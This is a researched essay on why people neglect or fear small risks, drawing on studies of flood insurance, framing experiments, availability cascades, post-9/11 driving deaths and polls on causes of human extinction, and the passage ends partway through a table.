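About 40% of federal flood insurance claims come from outside the mapped flood zones, although a line on a map can make the risk seem to stop there. Liberty Street Economics found that homes outside the zones were 15 percentage points less likely to have flood insurance than homes inside, after allowing for differences in local risk. Part of this gap comes from the rule that makes many owners inside the zones buy insurance, so the gap doesn't measure how many people misread the maps.

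Petkov and Ortega's study of New York suggests that many people just outside the flood zone understood their risk. Hurricane Sandy flooded about 30% of buildings within 250 metres of the zone, roughly a third of the rate inside it. Before the storm, owners near the zone held about 26 policies per 100 houses, also a third of the 78 per 100 inside. Some houses contain several households with separate policies, so the share of houses with insurance was lower than these rates.

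Flood maps can also be wrong. In Portland, a recording error by FEMA removed about 340 houses from the flood zone, and FEMA told their owners they no longer had to buy insurance. Netusil and colleagues suggest that this may have made the owners trust FEMA's programmes less and value its insurance less. Distrust of private insurers could have a similar effect, particularly among people whose claims were rejected, but there is little direct evidence of how much it matters.

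Claims Journal's *New Report Finds 77% of At-Risk Homes Outside FEMA Zones* (2025) describes a survey in which nearly 70% of people without flood insurance gave a lack of perceived risk as their main reason. Neptune, the Florida company behind the survey, sells flood insurance, so it has an interest in showing that people underestimate floods. The answer is also ambiguous. People might give it because they have misread a map, because they know the chance is 1% and treat it as zero, or because they live on a hill and their risk really is low.

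### After a flood or earthquake

If people go without insurance because a disaster seems too unlikely, living through one should lead them to buy it. The economist Justin Gallagher found in 2014 that purchases of flood insurance rose sharply after floods, both in flooded communities and in nearby ones, but the increase did not last. According to Petkov and Ortega, Gallagher concluded that direct experience and news coverage made people think floods were more likely, but that these beliefs soon faded.

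In a 2017 study, Carolyn Kousky found that insurance uptake had risen by 7% to 14% one year after a major storm, and that the increase had disappeared by the third year. If 30% of households were insured before the storm, an increase of this size would raise the share to between 32% and 34%, so most uninsured households would remain uninsured.

Kousky argued that most of the increase in uptake had little to do with beliefs. FEMA requires people who accept disaster aid to keep flood insurance for at least three years, and many seem to drop it once they can. On this view, uptake falls because the requirement ends, not necessarily because people forget the flood.

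Hurricane Sandy made it possible to compare the two explanations. Inside New York's flood zone, the rise in uptake had disappeared after three years, and the kinds of policies people bought suggested that FEMA's requirement had caused it. Just outside the zone, where owners buy insurance voluntarily, uptake stayed high for a decade or more. Petkov and Ortega conclude that many of these owners bought insurance because they had learned, perhaps for the first time, that their homes could flood.

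This result counts against the idea that people always forget a disaster within a few years. It also fits the threshold model, since a flood could permanently raise someone's estimate of the risk above their threshold. But policies outside the zone were cheap at the time, while some owners inside it may have dropped insurance they wanted to keep because they couldn't afford it. Evidence from one storm in one city can't show how often each of these happens.

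Kunreuther has found that people often cancel their policies after several years without another disaster. That would make sense to owners who saw insurance as an investment, because after five years without a flood they have paid five premiums and received nothing. But the chance of a flood in the sixth year may be the same as it was in the first.

In California, insurers report a surge of interest after noticeable earthquakes, according to United Policyholders' *Recent quakes push interest sales of policies in California*. Yet in 2014, 20 years after the Northridge earthquake near Los Angeles, fewer than 11% of Californians had earthquake insurance. Fading memories may be only part of the reason. Insurers paid more in claims after Northridge than they had collected in earthquake premiums over the previous 30 years, which gave them reason to charge more and offer less. Some households may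 have remembered Northridge well and still decided that the insurance was too expensive.

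## What decides whether a small chance is dismissed or feared?

People say they would pay many times the expected loss to avoid an unlikely electric shock, yet many leave their houses uninsured against floods. *Insurance for Low-Probability Hazards* (McClelland, Schulze and Coursey, 1993) reports both extremes in one experiment, with the same harm and the same odds. Participants bid real money for insurance against losing $4, at probabilities from 1% to 90%. Average bids were close to the expected loss except at 1%, where some people bid nothing and others bid far more than the expected loss of 4 cents.

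An expected loss of 4 cents is too small to deserve much attention, so the researchers raised the loss to $40 and kept the probability at 1%. The bids split in much the same way, and the split lasted through 50 rounds. But people learn less about a 1% risk from 50 rounds than one might expect, because there is about a 60% chance that the loss never happens in that time.

People also dismiss small risks outside the laboratory, even from hazards that score high on dread. Kunreuther, Meyer and colleagues (2002) write in *High Stakes Decision Making* that many people living where a nuclear waste facility might be built treat the risk as negligible.

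### Why an average bid can describe nobody

Suppose two groups of ten people bid for insurance against a 1% chance of losing $40. The expected loss is 40 cents. These bids are invented:

| | Bids | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Four of 30 cents, two of 40 cents, four of 50 cents | 40 cents | 40 cents |
| Group 2 | Seven of nothing, one of $1, two of $1.50 | 40 cents | 0 |

Each group's average bid was exactly proportional to the risk. But in Group 2, seven people ignored the risk, three offered at least two and a half times the expected loss, and nobody bid close to 40 cents.

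Changes in the average are just as hard to interpret. Suppose a leaflet about the risk raised the average bid to 60 cents in both groups. In Group 1, everyone might have raised their bid by half. In Group 2, one person might have gone from nothing to $2 while the other nine ignored the leaflet. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to report both how many people would pay anything and how much those people would pay.

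Some people neither dismiss a small chance nor fear it too much. In *Insurance Decisionmaking for Rare Events*, Kunreuther and Pauly ran an online experiment in which people decided over several periods whether to insure against a hurricane, knowing its probability and the damage it would do. Of the participants, 63% made choices consistent with expected utility theory. They may not have calculated anything, since a person who buys insurance out of habit can make the same choices.

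### Worry and perceived likelihood

In an experiment with large real stakes, Schade, Kunreuther and Kaas (2002, *Low-probability insurance decisions*) found that whether people paid nothing for insurance or too much was related to how concerned they were about the loss, but not to how probable they thought it was. Two neighbours who both put the chance of a flood at 1% could therefore respond in opposite ways because only one of them worries about it.

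In *Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters*, Schade, Kunreuther and Koellinger (2012) offered students insurance on an inherited painting or sculpture. Many would pay nothing, and many others would pay surprisingly large amounts. When the researchers left the probability vague, fewer people refused to pay, and the rest offered more. With vague odds, a thousandfold rise in the probability had almost no effect on payments, and worry mattered much more than people's own estimates of the chance of loss. The 2002 and 2012 papers describe very similar experiments, possibly the same one, so they should probably count as one piece of evidence.

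Worry sometimes does depend on perceived likelihood. In *Determinants of priority for risk reduction*, Baron, Hershey and Kunreuther (2002) asked experts and other people about a range of risks. How much people wanted action against a risk depended largely on how much they worried about it, which in turn depended largely on how probable they thought the harm was. People may worry more about likely harms than unlikely ones but still make little distinction among the very unlikely ones. This study also measured something different from the insurance research, since people can want someone to act against a risk without paying for it themselves.

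### Learning the odds from experience

Participants in most insurance experiments read the odds, while homeowners often go by what they have seen happen. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, compared these two ways of learning with 100 students at the Technion in Haifa. Half read a description of two options, with all the outcomes and probabilities. The other half saw two buttons, one for each option. Each click drew one outcome at random, and these students could click as often as they liked before choosing which button to play for real money.

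One of the six problems resembles an insurance decision. Students chose between losing 3 points for certain and taking a 10% chance of losing 32, which is a slightly larger loss on average. The certain loss was chosen by 64% of those who had read the odds and 28% of those who had learned from experience by clicking. Across all six problems, the two groups differed by an average of 36 percentage points, and each time the students who had clicked chose as if they gave the rare outcome too little weight. Only 25 students in each group answered each problem, so the individual percentages are rough, but five of the six differences were statistically significant.

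Small samples explain part of this. The median student clicked only 15 times, or about seven times per button, and an outcome with a 10% probability has a 48% chance of never appearing in seven draws. Averaged over the problems, 78% of the clicking group saw the rare outcome less often than expected from its probability. Students chose the option with a rare bad outcome 92% of the time when that outcome had come up less often than expected, and 50% of the time when it had come up at least as often as expected.

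A homeowner who has spent ten years in a house with a 1% annual flood risk has about a 90% chance of never having seen it flood. If it has flooded once, the flood rate in her own experience is 10% a year, ten times the true risk. Experience can therefore lead her to dismiss the risk or to fear it, depending on luck.

Hertwig and colleagues suggest that something similar may lead parents and doctors to disagree about vaccination. A parent can read that about 1 child in 14,000 has a seizure after the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough, but few doctors have ever seen a case.

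Someone who has never seen a flood may be underestimating its probability, not neglecting it. Fox and Hadar argued in 2006 that such sampling errors account for the gap between decisions based on description and those based on experience. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, argue that sampling error is only part of the explanation. If Fox and Hadar are right, telling people the true odds should correct most of the problem, but it may not if people also underweight rare events whose frequency they have judged correctly.

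### Giving a tiny probability something to stand next to

An accurate probability is of little use to people who can't tell whether it is large. In *Making Low Probabilities Useful*, Kunreuther, Novemsky and Kahneman (2001) gave people the probability of a serious accident at a chemical plant and tested whether they could judge how safe different plants were. Some of the information compared the plants with more familiar risks, such as dying in a car accident. They concluded that people need fairly rich context to tell low probabilities apart, especially scenarios at different points on the probability scale that evoke people's own feelings of risk.

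Kunreuther and his co-authors explain this with Hsee's concept of evaluability, how easily someone can judge whether a figure is high or low. A safety official might tell residents that living beside one plant for a year is about as dangerous as driving across the country, and that living beside another for a year is about as dangerous as driving to the shops. Residents could then use what they already feel about the two drives to judge the risks from the plants.

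Evaluability could explain probability neglect even when the outcome doesn't provoke strong emotion. It might also help explain the split in bids. A person with no feel for 1 in 100,000 might read it as "practically never" or as "it could happen to me", and either reading would make a moderate bid less likely. This is only a conjecture. Also, people who judge the risks of chemical plants better wouldn't necessarily buy more insurance or move house.

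### From one year to thirty

Stating a risk over a longer period can also make it look larger. A 1% annual chance of flood, for example, becomes a 26% chance of at least one flood over 30 years. If each year's risk is the same whatever happened the year before, the chance of avoiding a flood is 0.99 in any one year and 0.99 to the power 30, or about 0.74, over 30 years, which leaves a 26% chance of being flooded.

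This shouldn't change whether insurance is worth buying, because the premiums add up as well. For the $200,000 house in the earlier example, fair premiums over 30 years would total $60,000, the same as the expected damage if the owner rebuilt after every flood. But a household with a 2% threshold of concern might ignore a 1% chance of a flood each year and still take notice of a 26% chance of at least one flood in 30 years.

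*Broad Bracketing for Low Probability Events* (Chaudhry, Hand and Kunreuther, 2020) reports six online experiments that tested this. In the first, people chose between a certain loss of 45 cents and a 1% chance of losing $45. Most of the others presented the choice as flood insurance. Some participants saw the 1% figure, and others saw only the chance of at least one loss over a longer period. In the experiments listed below, people started with $95, and about one participant in 100 received what was left of it in real money.

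| Setting | People compared | Figure shown instead of 1% | Rise in share choosing protection, first round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gamble | 1,076 | 26% over 30 plays | 11.7 points |
| Flood insurance | 2,076 | 26% over 30 years | 15.2 points |
| Flood insurance, losses carried forward | 1,051 | 26% over 30 years | 12.5 points |
| Flood insurance, flood-prone US counties | 1,019 | 26% over 30 years | 5.7 points |
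| Flood insurance, several periods | 1,081 | 5% over 5 years | 14.1 points |
| | | 10% over 10 years | 16.0 points |
| | | 26% over 30 years | 17.3 points |
| | | 87% over 200 years | 16.8 points |

The effect was smallest among people from flood-prone counties, but 72% of them bought insurance even when they saw the 1% figure, about 10 points more than in the two earlier flood experiments.

Chaudhry and colleagues also tested whether the effect would wear off with experience. Each of these experiments had 15 rounds, and participants learned after every round whether a loss had occurred. The gap between those who saw the long-period figure and those who saw 1% stayed much the same throughout, except in the flood-prone sample, where it disappeared in the round after a flood and came back later. In the experiment with several periods, some people who had seen the five-year figure dropped their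 insurance after five rounds without a flood, apparently thinking that the danger had passed. Because 15 online rounds pass quickly, the results don't show whether the effect would last through 15 annual renewals with real bills to pay.

People's responses did not detectably differ between 5% over five years and 87% over 200 years. This fits a threshold that most people have already crossed at 5%. It would also make sense if people understood that all the figures described the same annual risk, but then the long-period figures should have had no advantage over 1% a year.

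The sixth experiment, in which 2,303 participants each made one decision, varied the probability and the length of the period separately. More than 55% bought insurance against a 10% chance of flood over ten years, compared with less than 40% for a 1% chance over ten years. But for probabilities below 50%, people behaved much the same whether the period was 10 years or 200. A 10% chance over ten years is about 1.05% a year, and the same chance over 200 years is about 0.05% a year, so they largely overlooked a twentyfold difference in annual risk.

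Restating a risk over a longer period can therefore lead more people to buy insurance without making their responses more proportionate to the risk. Chaudhry and colleagues suggest giving both the one-year and 30-year figures if officials worry about making people overreact. In the flood-prone sample, people who saw both figures bought insurance about 3 percentage points more often than those who saw only the one-year figure, and about 2 points less often than those who saw only the 30-year figure. These differences are small and come from an analysis the researchers had not planned.

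### Flood photographs and a statistics lesson

*Comparing the Effects of Behaviorally-Informed Interventions on Flood Insurance Demand* (Bradt, 2019) compares two nudges, which change how a choice looks, with a short lesson meant to improve people's reasoning. Bradt recruited 331 people online and analysed the answers of 320. Participants imagined owning a $300,000 house by the coast with a 1% annual chance of a flood that would do $75,000 of damage. They gave the most they would pay for insurance, with none of their own money at stake. The expected loss was $62.50 a month.

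A control group saw only the 1% figure. The lesson explained how to think of probabilities as frequencies, so that 1% means 1 in 100. The first nudge added the 26% chance over 30 years. The second nudge added the same figure, facts about coastal flooding, a reminder of the 2017 hurricanes and photographs of flooded places.

| What people saw | Would pay something | Average among those who would pay | Average for everyone |
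|---|---|---|---|
| 1% a year | 89% | $65.39 | $58.30 |
| Statistics lesson | 81% | $60.97 | $49.63 |
| 1% a year and 26% over 30 years | 89% | $68.68 | $61.15 |
| Both figures, flood facts and photographs | 99% | $72.51 | $71.46 |

Bradt estimated that, compared with the control group, the nudge with photographs raised monthly payments by $12.50 and the lesson lowered them by $10.74, after allowing for differences such as past experience of floods. The 30-year figure without photographs had no reliable effect. In a simpler comparison of group averages, only the $22 gap between the photograph and lesson groups was statistically reliable, so the evidence that the lesson backfired is fairly weak.

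If it did backfire, Bradt's explanation is that "1 in 100" reminded people how unlikely the flood was and so helped them dismiss it. The figures fit this, since a little over half of the drop in the average came from people who would pay nothing. About half of the rise with the photographs came from people who would otherwise have refused. When Bradt also allowed for people's general attitudes to safety and money, and for how far they said they would worry about and prepare for a flood, the effect of the photographs shrank to about $8 and was no longer reliable, as one would expect if the photographs worked partly by making people worry.

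People did not bid far above the expected loss of $62.50, but the answer form did not let them. They gave their maximum bid on a slider that ran from $0 to $125, so they could offer at most twice the expected loss. The expected loss was also the slider's exact midpoint, which may be one reason the average bids were so close to it.

Bradt's weak result for the 30-year figure doesn't contradict Chaudhry and colleagues. His participants also saw the one-year figure, and each group had only about 80 people, too few to detect an effect as small as the 3 points Chaudhry and colleagues found when they showed both figures.

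### Insuring several perils at once

Insurers can also raise the actual probability of a claim by covering several perils in one policy. A household that ignores flood risk might still buy a policy that covers both flood and burglary, because it is much more likely to make a claim.

In *Can we nudge insurance demand by bundling natural disaster risks*, Robinson and Botzen (2023) asked 597 homeowners in the Netherlands and the United Kingdom how much they would pay to insure against flood, fire and burglary, separately and all together. The annual chances were 1 in 1,250 for a flood, 1 in 2,000 for a fire and 1 in 100 for a burglary. Together they come to about 1.1%, some 14 times the chance of a flood alone. The researchers set the damage so that each peril had the same expected loss, €64 a year in the Dutch version.

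If ignoring small probabilities were the main obstacle, owners should have offered more for the combined policy than for the three separate policies added together. Dutch owners showed no reliable difference, and British owners offered less for the combined policy. In the Netherlands, 34% would pay more than the expected loss for flood cover and 38% would do so for combined cover. In the UK, the shares were 55% and 43%. More of the British owners had lived through a flood. That experience raised what people would pay for flood cover alone but not for the combined policy, perhaps because they were also thinking about the other perils.

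Naming each danger separately may also make insurance look more valuable. In *Framing, Probability Distortions, and Insurance Decisions*, Johnson, Hershey and colleagues (1993) found that people's hypothetical insurance choices broke basic laws of probability. For example, people would pay more for hospital cover against "any disease or accident" than for cover "for any reason", although the second covers everything the first does.

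Earlier experiments on combined cover have had conflicting results. Robinson and Botzen describe a 1977 study by Slovic and his co-authors in which 151 people spent 30% more points on a policy covering both a likely and an unlikely loss than on two separate policies. The 254 students in the experiment with the painting showed a similar preference. But in a 1979 study of 158 students and 68 clients of an insurance agency, people who offered less for comprehensive cover outnumbered those who offered more.

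Actual uptake in the UK is far higher than these answers suggest. About 95% of British homeowners have flood cover, according to Robinson and Botzen, because standard home insurance includes it and anyone who wants a mortgage needs basic cover. Most owners therefore never have to decide whether a flood is likely enough to insure against.

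## What makes a rare or purely imagined catastrophe hold public attention?

Protection against rare dangers usually depends on enough people thinking about those dangers first, although British homeowners can be insured against floods without ever thinking about them. Dread alone does not ensure this attention, since people can dread a hazard they rarely think about. Attention also depends on what people can remember or picture, and on what others around them are discussing.

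### Ease of recall

People often judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind, a shortcut that Tversky and Kahneman (1973) named the availability heuristic. In one of their experiments, people heard a recording of 39 names, either 19 famous women and 20 less famous men or 19 famous men and 20 less famous women. Afterwards, 80 of 99 people wrongly thought the sex with the famous names was the larger group.

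Judging how likely an event is by how easily examples come to mind, known as availability, usually works well because common events are easier to remember than rare ones. It misleads people when an event is memorable for another reason, such as heavy news coverage. Availability may partly explain why flood insurance sells better just after a flood.

Availability can also make people complacent. In *Worst-Case Scenarios*, written for The New Republic after Hurricane Sandy, Sunstein pointed out that people who remember officials exaggerating earlier dangers may decide there is nothing to fear this time. He thinks this was a serious problem among New Orleans residents who neglected the risk from Hurricane Katrina.

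### Events that seem to warn of worse

Some accidents alarm people far more than their harm would suggest. In *Science*, Slovic explains this by an event's signal value, meaning how far people take it as a sign that worse may follow. A train wreck that kills many people may cause little disturbance beyond the victims' families and friends, because trains are familiar, whereas a small accident at a nuclear reactor can have enormous consequences. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania killed nobody, but it led to stricter regulation and greater public opposition to nuclear power.

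Reacting more strongly to the reactor accident than to a train wreck can be reasonable. Suppose a resident is 99% sure that a new kind of plant has a serious accident once in 10,000 years of operation, but allows a 1% chance that the true rate is once in 100 years. Overall, she puts the chance of a serious accident at about 0.02% a year. If the plant has an accident in its first year, the two rates become about equally likely, and her estimate rises to about 0.5%, about 25 times higher. One more train wreck would hardly change her estimate for trains, because she already has a long record of train accidents.

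### How other people magnify a risk

Few people learn about a distant accident firsthand. In 1988, Roger Kasperson, Ortwin Renn and colleagues, including Slovic, proposed a framework called the social amplification of risk to describe what happens to news as it spreads. Scientists, officials, reporters, campaigners and friends each pass on some of the information and leave out the rest. An event gets more attention if coverage is heavy, if experts disagree in public, or if the reports are dramatic.

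When people react, sales or house prices fall, victims sue and governments write new rules. These effects can spread to other companies and industries, and reporters may cover them, which starts the process again. The same process can also make a danger seem smaller, when nobody along the way thinks news of it is worth passing on.

The framework is more useful for describing a scare afterwards than for predicting one, because it lists the factors that can magnify a risk but not how much each one matters. The term "amplification" also implies that someone knows the true size of the risk, which people often dispute.

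### Self-reinforcing alarm

*Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) describes how alarm can grow through repetition. When some people say that a thing is dangerous, others hear the claim more often, find it more plausible, and repeat it, which makes it more plausible still. Kuran and Sunstein call this an availability cascade, and they think people join in both to learn from others and to avoid disapproval.

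Copying other people's beliefs is often sensible for someone with little information. In a 1997 experiment by the economists Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt, people took turns guessing which of two urns the experimenters were using. Urn A held two balls of one kind and one of another, and urn B held the reverse. Each person privately saw one ball before announcing a guess.

Suppose the first two people both guess A. If the third sees a ball that points to B, she has two pieces of evidence for A and one for B, so A is still twice as likely. She should guess A whatever she sees, and so should everyone after her. But there is a 1 in 9 chance that the first two balls were both misleading, and then the whole group may get it wrong. Cascades, whether right or wrong, formed in about three-quarters of the rounds in which they were possible.

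The wish to avoid disapproval can be modelled with thresholds, which the sociologist Mark Granovetter used in 1978 to model riots and other group behaviour. Imagine ten neighbours who live near a waste dump. One will call it dangerous even if nobody else does, another once one person has spoken, a third once two have, and so on up to the last, who waits for nine. All ten end up speaking out. On a second street, everything is the same except that the neighbour who was waiting for one person waits for two, so the first speaks alone and nobody joins in. A journalist would find ten alarmed residents on the first street and only one on the second, although the two streets are almost equally worried.

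People who understand how availability cascades work can try to start one. Kuran and Sunstein call them availability entrepreneurs. Their examples include environmental groups, as well as companies that publicise huge damages awards to win support for limiting lawsuits. They accept that such campaigns often do good by drawing attention to neglected problems.

### Love Canal and Alar

Kuran and Sunstein's main example is Love Canal in Niagara Falls, New York. Between 1942 and 1953, a chemical company filled an abandoned canal there with more than 21,000 tons of waste, covered it with earth and sold the land to the school board for $1. A school and over 200 houses followed. The canal overflowed in 1976 after years of heavy rain, and the local press began reporting residents' fears. In early 1978, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) confirmed low levels of carcinogens in nearby basements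 but said the levels were not threatening.

That June, the newspaper stories alarmed a local housewife, Lois Gibbs. She went door to door with a petition and became president of the homeowners' association. In August, the state's health commissioner called the site a "great and imminent peril" and wanted pregnant women and children under two to leave, so other residents asked why their health mattered less. The governor, who was facing an election, agreed to move 239 families. President Carter declared an emergency.

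Scientists soon said that officials had overstated the danger, but anyone who questioned the danger risked accusations of a cover-up. In 1980, a leaked study that had found chromosome abnormalities in 11 of 36 residents reached the front page of the *New York Times* before other scientists had reviewed it. They later rejected it as flawed. Carter then ordered the relocation of another 700 families. The same year, Congress passed the Superfund law to clean up waste sites, and by 1994 it had allocated $13.6 billion for the cleanup.

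Public concern about hazardous waste sites persisted. In a 1987 EPA study, Americans ranked them first among environmental problems, ahead of pesticides and water pollution. The ranking did not include problems such as crime or unemployment, so it shows only that the sites were a high priority among environmental problems.

Kuran and Sunstein say that nobody has proved that Love Canal ever posed a significant risk, and cite several follow-up studies that found no unusual health problems. That conclusion looks less secure since Austin and colleagues reported, in a 2011 article in *Environmental Research*, more premature births than expected among children born near the canal before the evacuation. Kuran and Sunstein also relied heavily on Wildavsky, who co-founded the cultural theory of risk and was sceptical of many environmental alarms.

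Their second example, the Alar scare of 1989, developed much more quickly. Growers sprayed Alar on apples to keep them on the trees longer. Using early results from an animal study, the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, estimated that Alar would cause cancer in about 1 in 4,200 exposed preschool children, or between 4,700 and 6,200 children. The group planned its publicity so that people would hear the message from many outlets within a short time. The television programme *60 Minutes* showed an apple with a skull and crossbones. Shops and schools removed apples, and one caller asked whether to pour apple juice down the drain or take it to a toxic waste dump. The apple industry in Washington State lost at least $125 million in six months.

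The EPA put the risk at 1 in 111,000, and later at 1 in 250,000. At the lower rate, the group's forecast would shrink to roughly 80 to 100 cancers. A parent who stopped buying apples after hearing only the 1 in 4,200 figure was therefore probably overestimating the risk rather than neglecting probability. The overestimate is itself disputed, because two health experts, David Rall and Philip Landrigan, argued in the *Washington Post* in 1998 that the campaign against Alar rested on solid science.

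Kuran and Sunstein say they chose these cases because they illustrate the theory well. The cases are good evidence that cascades happen, but they can't show how often alarm spreads this way, or how often it draws attention to a danger that turns out to be serious.

### Driving instead of flying after September 11

On September 11, 2001, terrorists killed about 3,000 people, including 256 on four airliners. In *Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire*, Gigerenzer (2006) tested whether some Americans who avoided flying after the attacks drove instead and died in crashes.

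Air travel was 20% lower in October 2001 than a year earlier, and still 12% lower in December. Before the September 11 attacks, Americans had been driving about 0.9% more than the year before. This increase rose to about 3% for the 12 months after the attacks, then fell to 0.5%. On rural interstate highways, which carry much of the long-distance traffic, the increase was 5.2% in the last three months of 2001.

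Gigerenzer compared each month's fatal crashes with the average for that month in 1996–2000. He added nine to the average because the months before the attacks had slightly more fatal crashes than average. This left 1,505 extra fatal crashes over 12 months, or 1,595 deaths at 1.06 deaths per crash. That is about six times the number of people who died on the planes.

The excess was about 125 crashes a month, in a country that had between 2,500 and 3,500 a month. In the five earlier years, the largest deviation for a given month was typically about 115, so one month above the baseline would mean little. But all 12 months were above it, and the excess ended when the extra driving did.

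Su, Tran and colleagues (2009), in *Driving under the influence (of stress)*, reanalysed the data behind Gigerenzer's earlier estimate of 353 extra deaths in the last three months of 2001. They found no reliable national increase in driving or in deaths. Deaths did increase in the Northeast, as did fatal accidents in which the police cited someone for alcohol or drugs. The researchers suggest that stress made people living near the attacks drive worse. But their test of national driving used only nine monthly figures, so it could easily have missed a moderate rise.

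Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon (2009), in *Driving fatalities after 9/11*, estimated 327 extra driving deaths a month in late 2001, after allowing for weather, road conditions and long-term trends. That is about three times Gigerenzer's figure for the same months. They put the total at up to 2,300.

Another reply to Gigerenzer, *Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents*, examines whether he committed the ecological fallacy, which means drawing conclusions about individuals from figures for a whole group. Nobody recorded which drivers would otherwise have flown, so national totals can't show that those drivers were the ones who died. Fear may not have been the only reason people drove, because new security checks had made flying slower. Road deaths probably increased, but the size of the increase and fear's role in it remain uncertain.

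Many travellers who avoided planes may have expected more hijackings, so their choice was not necessarily probability neglect. But Gigerenzer cites a calculation that driving 12 miles is about as deadly as a nonstop flight from Boston to Los Angeles. The drive is about 3,000 miles, so travellers would have had to believe that flying had become around 250 times as dangerous for driving to seem safer.

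Fear of an attack does not always lead to more deaths on the road. After bombs killed about 200 people on commuter trains in Madrid in 2004, Spaniards took fewer trains for two months but did not drive more, and fatal crashes fell. In *Terrorism, dread risk and bicycle accidents*, Ayton, Murray and Hampton (2019) found that people in London used the Underground less after the 2005 bombings, and looked at whether cycling accidents had increased.

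### When there is nothing to remember

Millions of people saw the September 11 attacks on television. People have to imagine a catastrophe that has never happened, and some are hard to imagine.

Earlier studies had found that imagining an event makes it seem more likely. People who had imagined being arrested, for instance, thought it more likely that they would be. In *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease*, Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues (1985) tested what happens when an event is difficult to imagine. They told students about an invented disease that was said to be spreading on their campus. Some students read about symptoms that were easy to picture, such as muscle aches and severe headaches. Others read about symptoms that were harder to picture, including an inflamed liver, a malfunctioning nervous system and a vague sense of disorientation.

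Students who imagined having symptoms that were easy to picture thought they were more likely to catch the disease than students who had only read about it. Those who tried to imagine symptoms that were hard to picture thought they were less likely to catch it. They seem to have taken the difficulty of picturing the illness as a sign that they wouldn't get it. A campaign that asks people to imagine an obscure danger could therefore make them less concerned. But this was one experiment about an illness, and it measured perceived likelihood, not worry or action.

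Imagining a catastrophe may also do little to raise its perceived risk when people can already picture it clearly. *A Terrible Future* (2019) reports that people who imagined a future terrorist attack saw terrorism as no riskier than a control group did. One possible reason is that news coverage had already made such attacks easy to imagine.

People may not see a catastrophe that kills everyone as much worse than one that kills most people. Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber studied this in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), using a comparison adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Participants considered three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Most ranked them in that order, from best to worst. But only about 23% of the American participants in the basic version said the difference between the second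 and third outcomes was greater than the difference between the first and second.

If only deaths count, the majority was right, because four times as many people die in the first step as in the second. Extinction also prevents every future generation, and people gave this more weight in other versions of the question. The share who saw the second step as greater rose to about 44% when the victims were zebras, to about half when the researchers asked people to consider the long-term consequences, and to about three-quarters when humanity would otherwise have had a very long and good future.

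The word "extinction" may therefore add little to the alarm people already feel about billions of deaths, unless something prompts them to think about the future that would be lost. But Schubert and colleagues studied moral judgments, so their results don't show which disasters people think about in daily life.

### Nuclear war, asteroids and the year 2000 bug

Three dangers that attracted wide attention before any catastrophe happened differ in useful ways:

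| | Nuclear war, 1983 | Asteroid impact, 1994 | Year 2000 bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precedent | Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but no war between nuclear powers | The extinction of the dinosaurs, and a comet hitting Jupiter | Small date errors, but no widespread failure |
| Imagery | A film showing the destruction of Kansas City | Telescope pictures of scars on Jupiter | Weak, since the fault was in computer code |
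| Deadline | None | None | January 1, 2000 |
| Body able to act | The US and Soviet governments, if they could agree | NASA | Each organisation, for its own computers |
| Action | An arms treaty in 1987, for many reasons | A search for large asteroids | Repairs around the world |

On November 20, 1983, about 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas City and the slow deaths of survivors in a nearby town. Several research teams questioned people before and after the broadcast. Studies by Schofield and Pavelchak and by Feldman and Sigelman, both from 1985, suggest that the film had more effect on how much people thought and worried about nuclear war than on their views on arms policy.

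The film may have done little to change viewers' attitudes. In June 1982, up to a million people had marched in New York against nuclear weapons, and most viewers must already have had some picture of a nuclear explosion. President Reagan, who saw the film before the broadcast, wrote in his diary that it had left him "greatly depressed". Four years later, he signed a treaty with the Soviet Union abolishing a whole class of missiles. But the Soviets had a new leader by then, and nobody can say how much the film contributed to the treaty.

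The US government needed much less public pressure to act on asteroids. In July 1994, more than 20 fragments of Comet Shoemaker–Levy 9 hit Jupiter over about a week. Astronomers had predicted the collision a year earlier, so telescopes around the world were ready, and some of the dark marks it left were about as wide as the Earth. During the impacts, a committee of the US House of Representatives told NASA to plan a search for large objects that might hit the Earth. In 1998, NASA set a goal of finding 90% of the near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre across within ten years, and it met that goal only slightly late. In 2022, it crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid and changed its orbit.

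The collision gave politicians a recent event and striking pictures, although Congress had already asked NASA to study the problem in 1990. The asteroid search cost only about $4 million a year for much of its first decade, one agency could carry it out, and hardly anyone had a reason to oppose it. The search shows that governments can act on a rare catastrophe even when the public isn't especially frightened.

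The year 2000 bug had the weakest imagery. Many programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they might treat 2000 as 1900. Everyone knew when the problem would arrive, and each company or agency could fix its own systems without waiting for the others. The US government set up a council to coordinate the work in 1998, and estimates of the worldwide cost ran to hundreds of billions of dollars. As the repairs went ahead, the share of Americans who told Gallup they expected major problems fell from about a third in mid-1998 to under a tenth in December 1999.

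Few serious failures followed. Engineers credit the repairs, while sceptics point out that countries such as Italy and Russia had done much less and also had few problems. The lack of failures has probably made the next warning harder to believe, which would fit Sunstein's point about remembered false alarms.

Comparing the three cases can't separate the effects of a deadline and a clear division of work, because the year 2000 bug had both. All three dangers also attracted attention, so a fair test would include unprecedented dangers that people ignored despite good pictures or a clear deadline.

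### Where AI ranks among causes of extinction

In YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 1,128 US citizens chose up to three of the most likely causes of human extinction from a list of 11. "Robots / artificial intelligence" came fifth with 16%, ahead of volcanoes and tsunamis with 15%. The margin of error was 3.8 points, so its exact rank is uncertain. AI has been in the news much more since that August's poll, and its share may have changed.

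Polls that ask in other ways give different results. In April 2023, YouGov asked 1,000 US citizens how concerned they were about each of nine possible causes of extinction. In 2024, the research organisation Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 British adults to write down the three things most likely to cause extinction within 100 years, without giving them a list.

| Cause | Chosen from a list, US, 2025 | At least somewhat concerned, US, 2023 | Named without a list, Britain, 2024 |
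|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war or weapons | 55% | 66% | 42% |
| Climate change | 34% | 52% | 58% |
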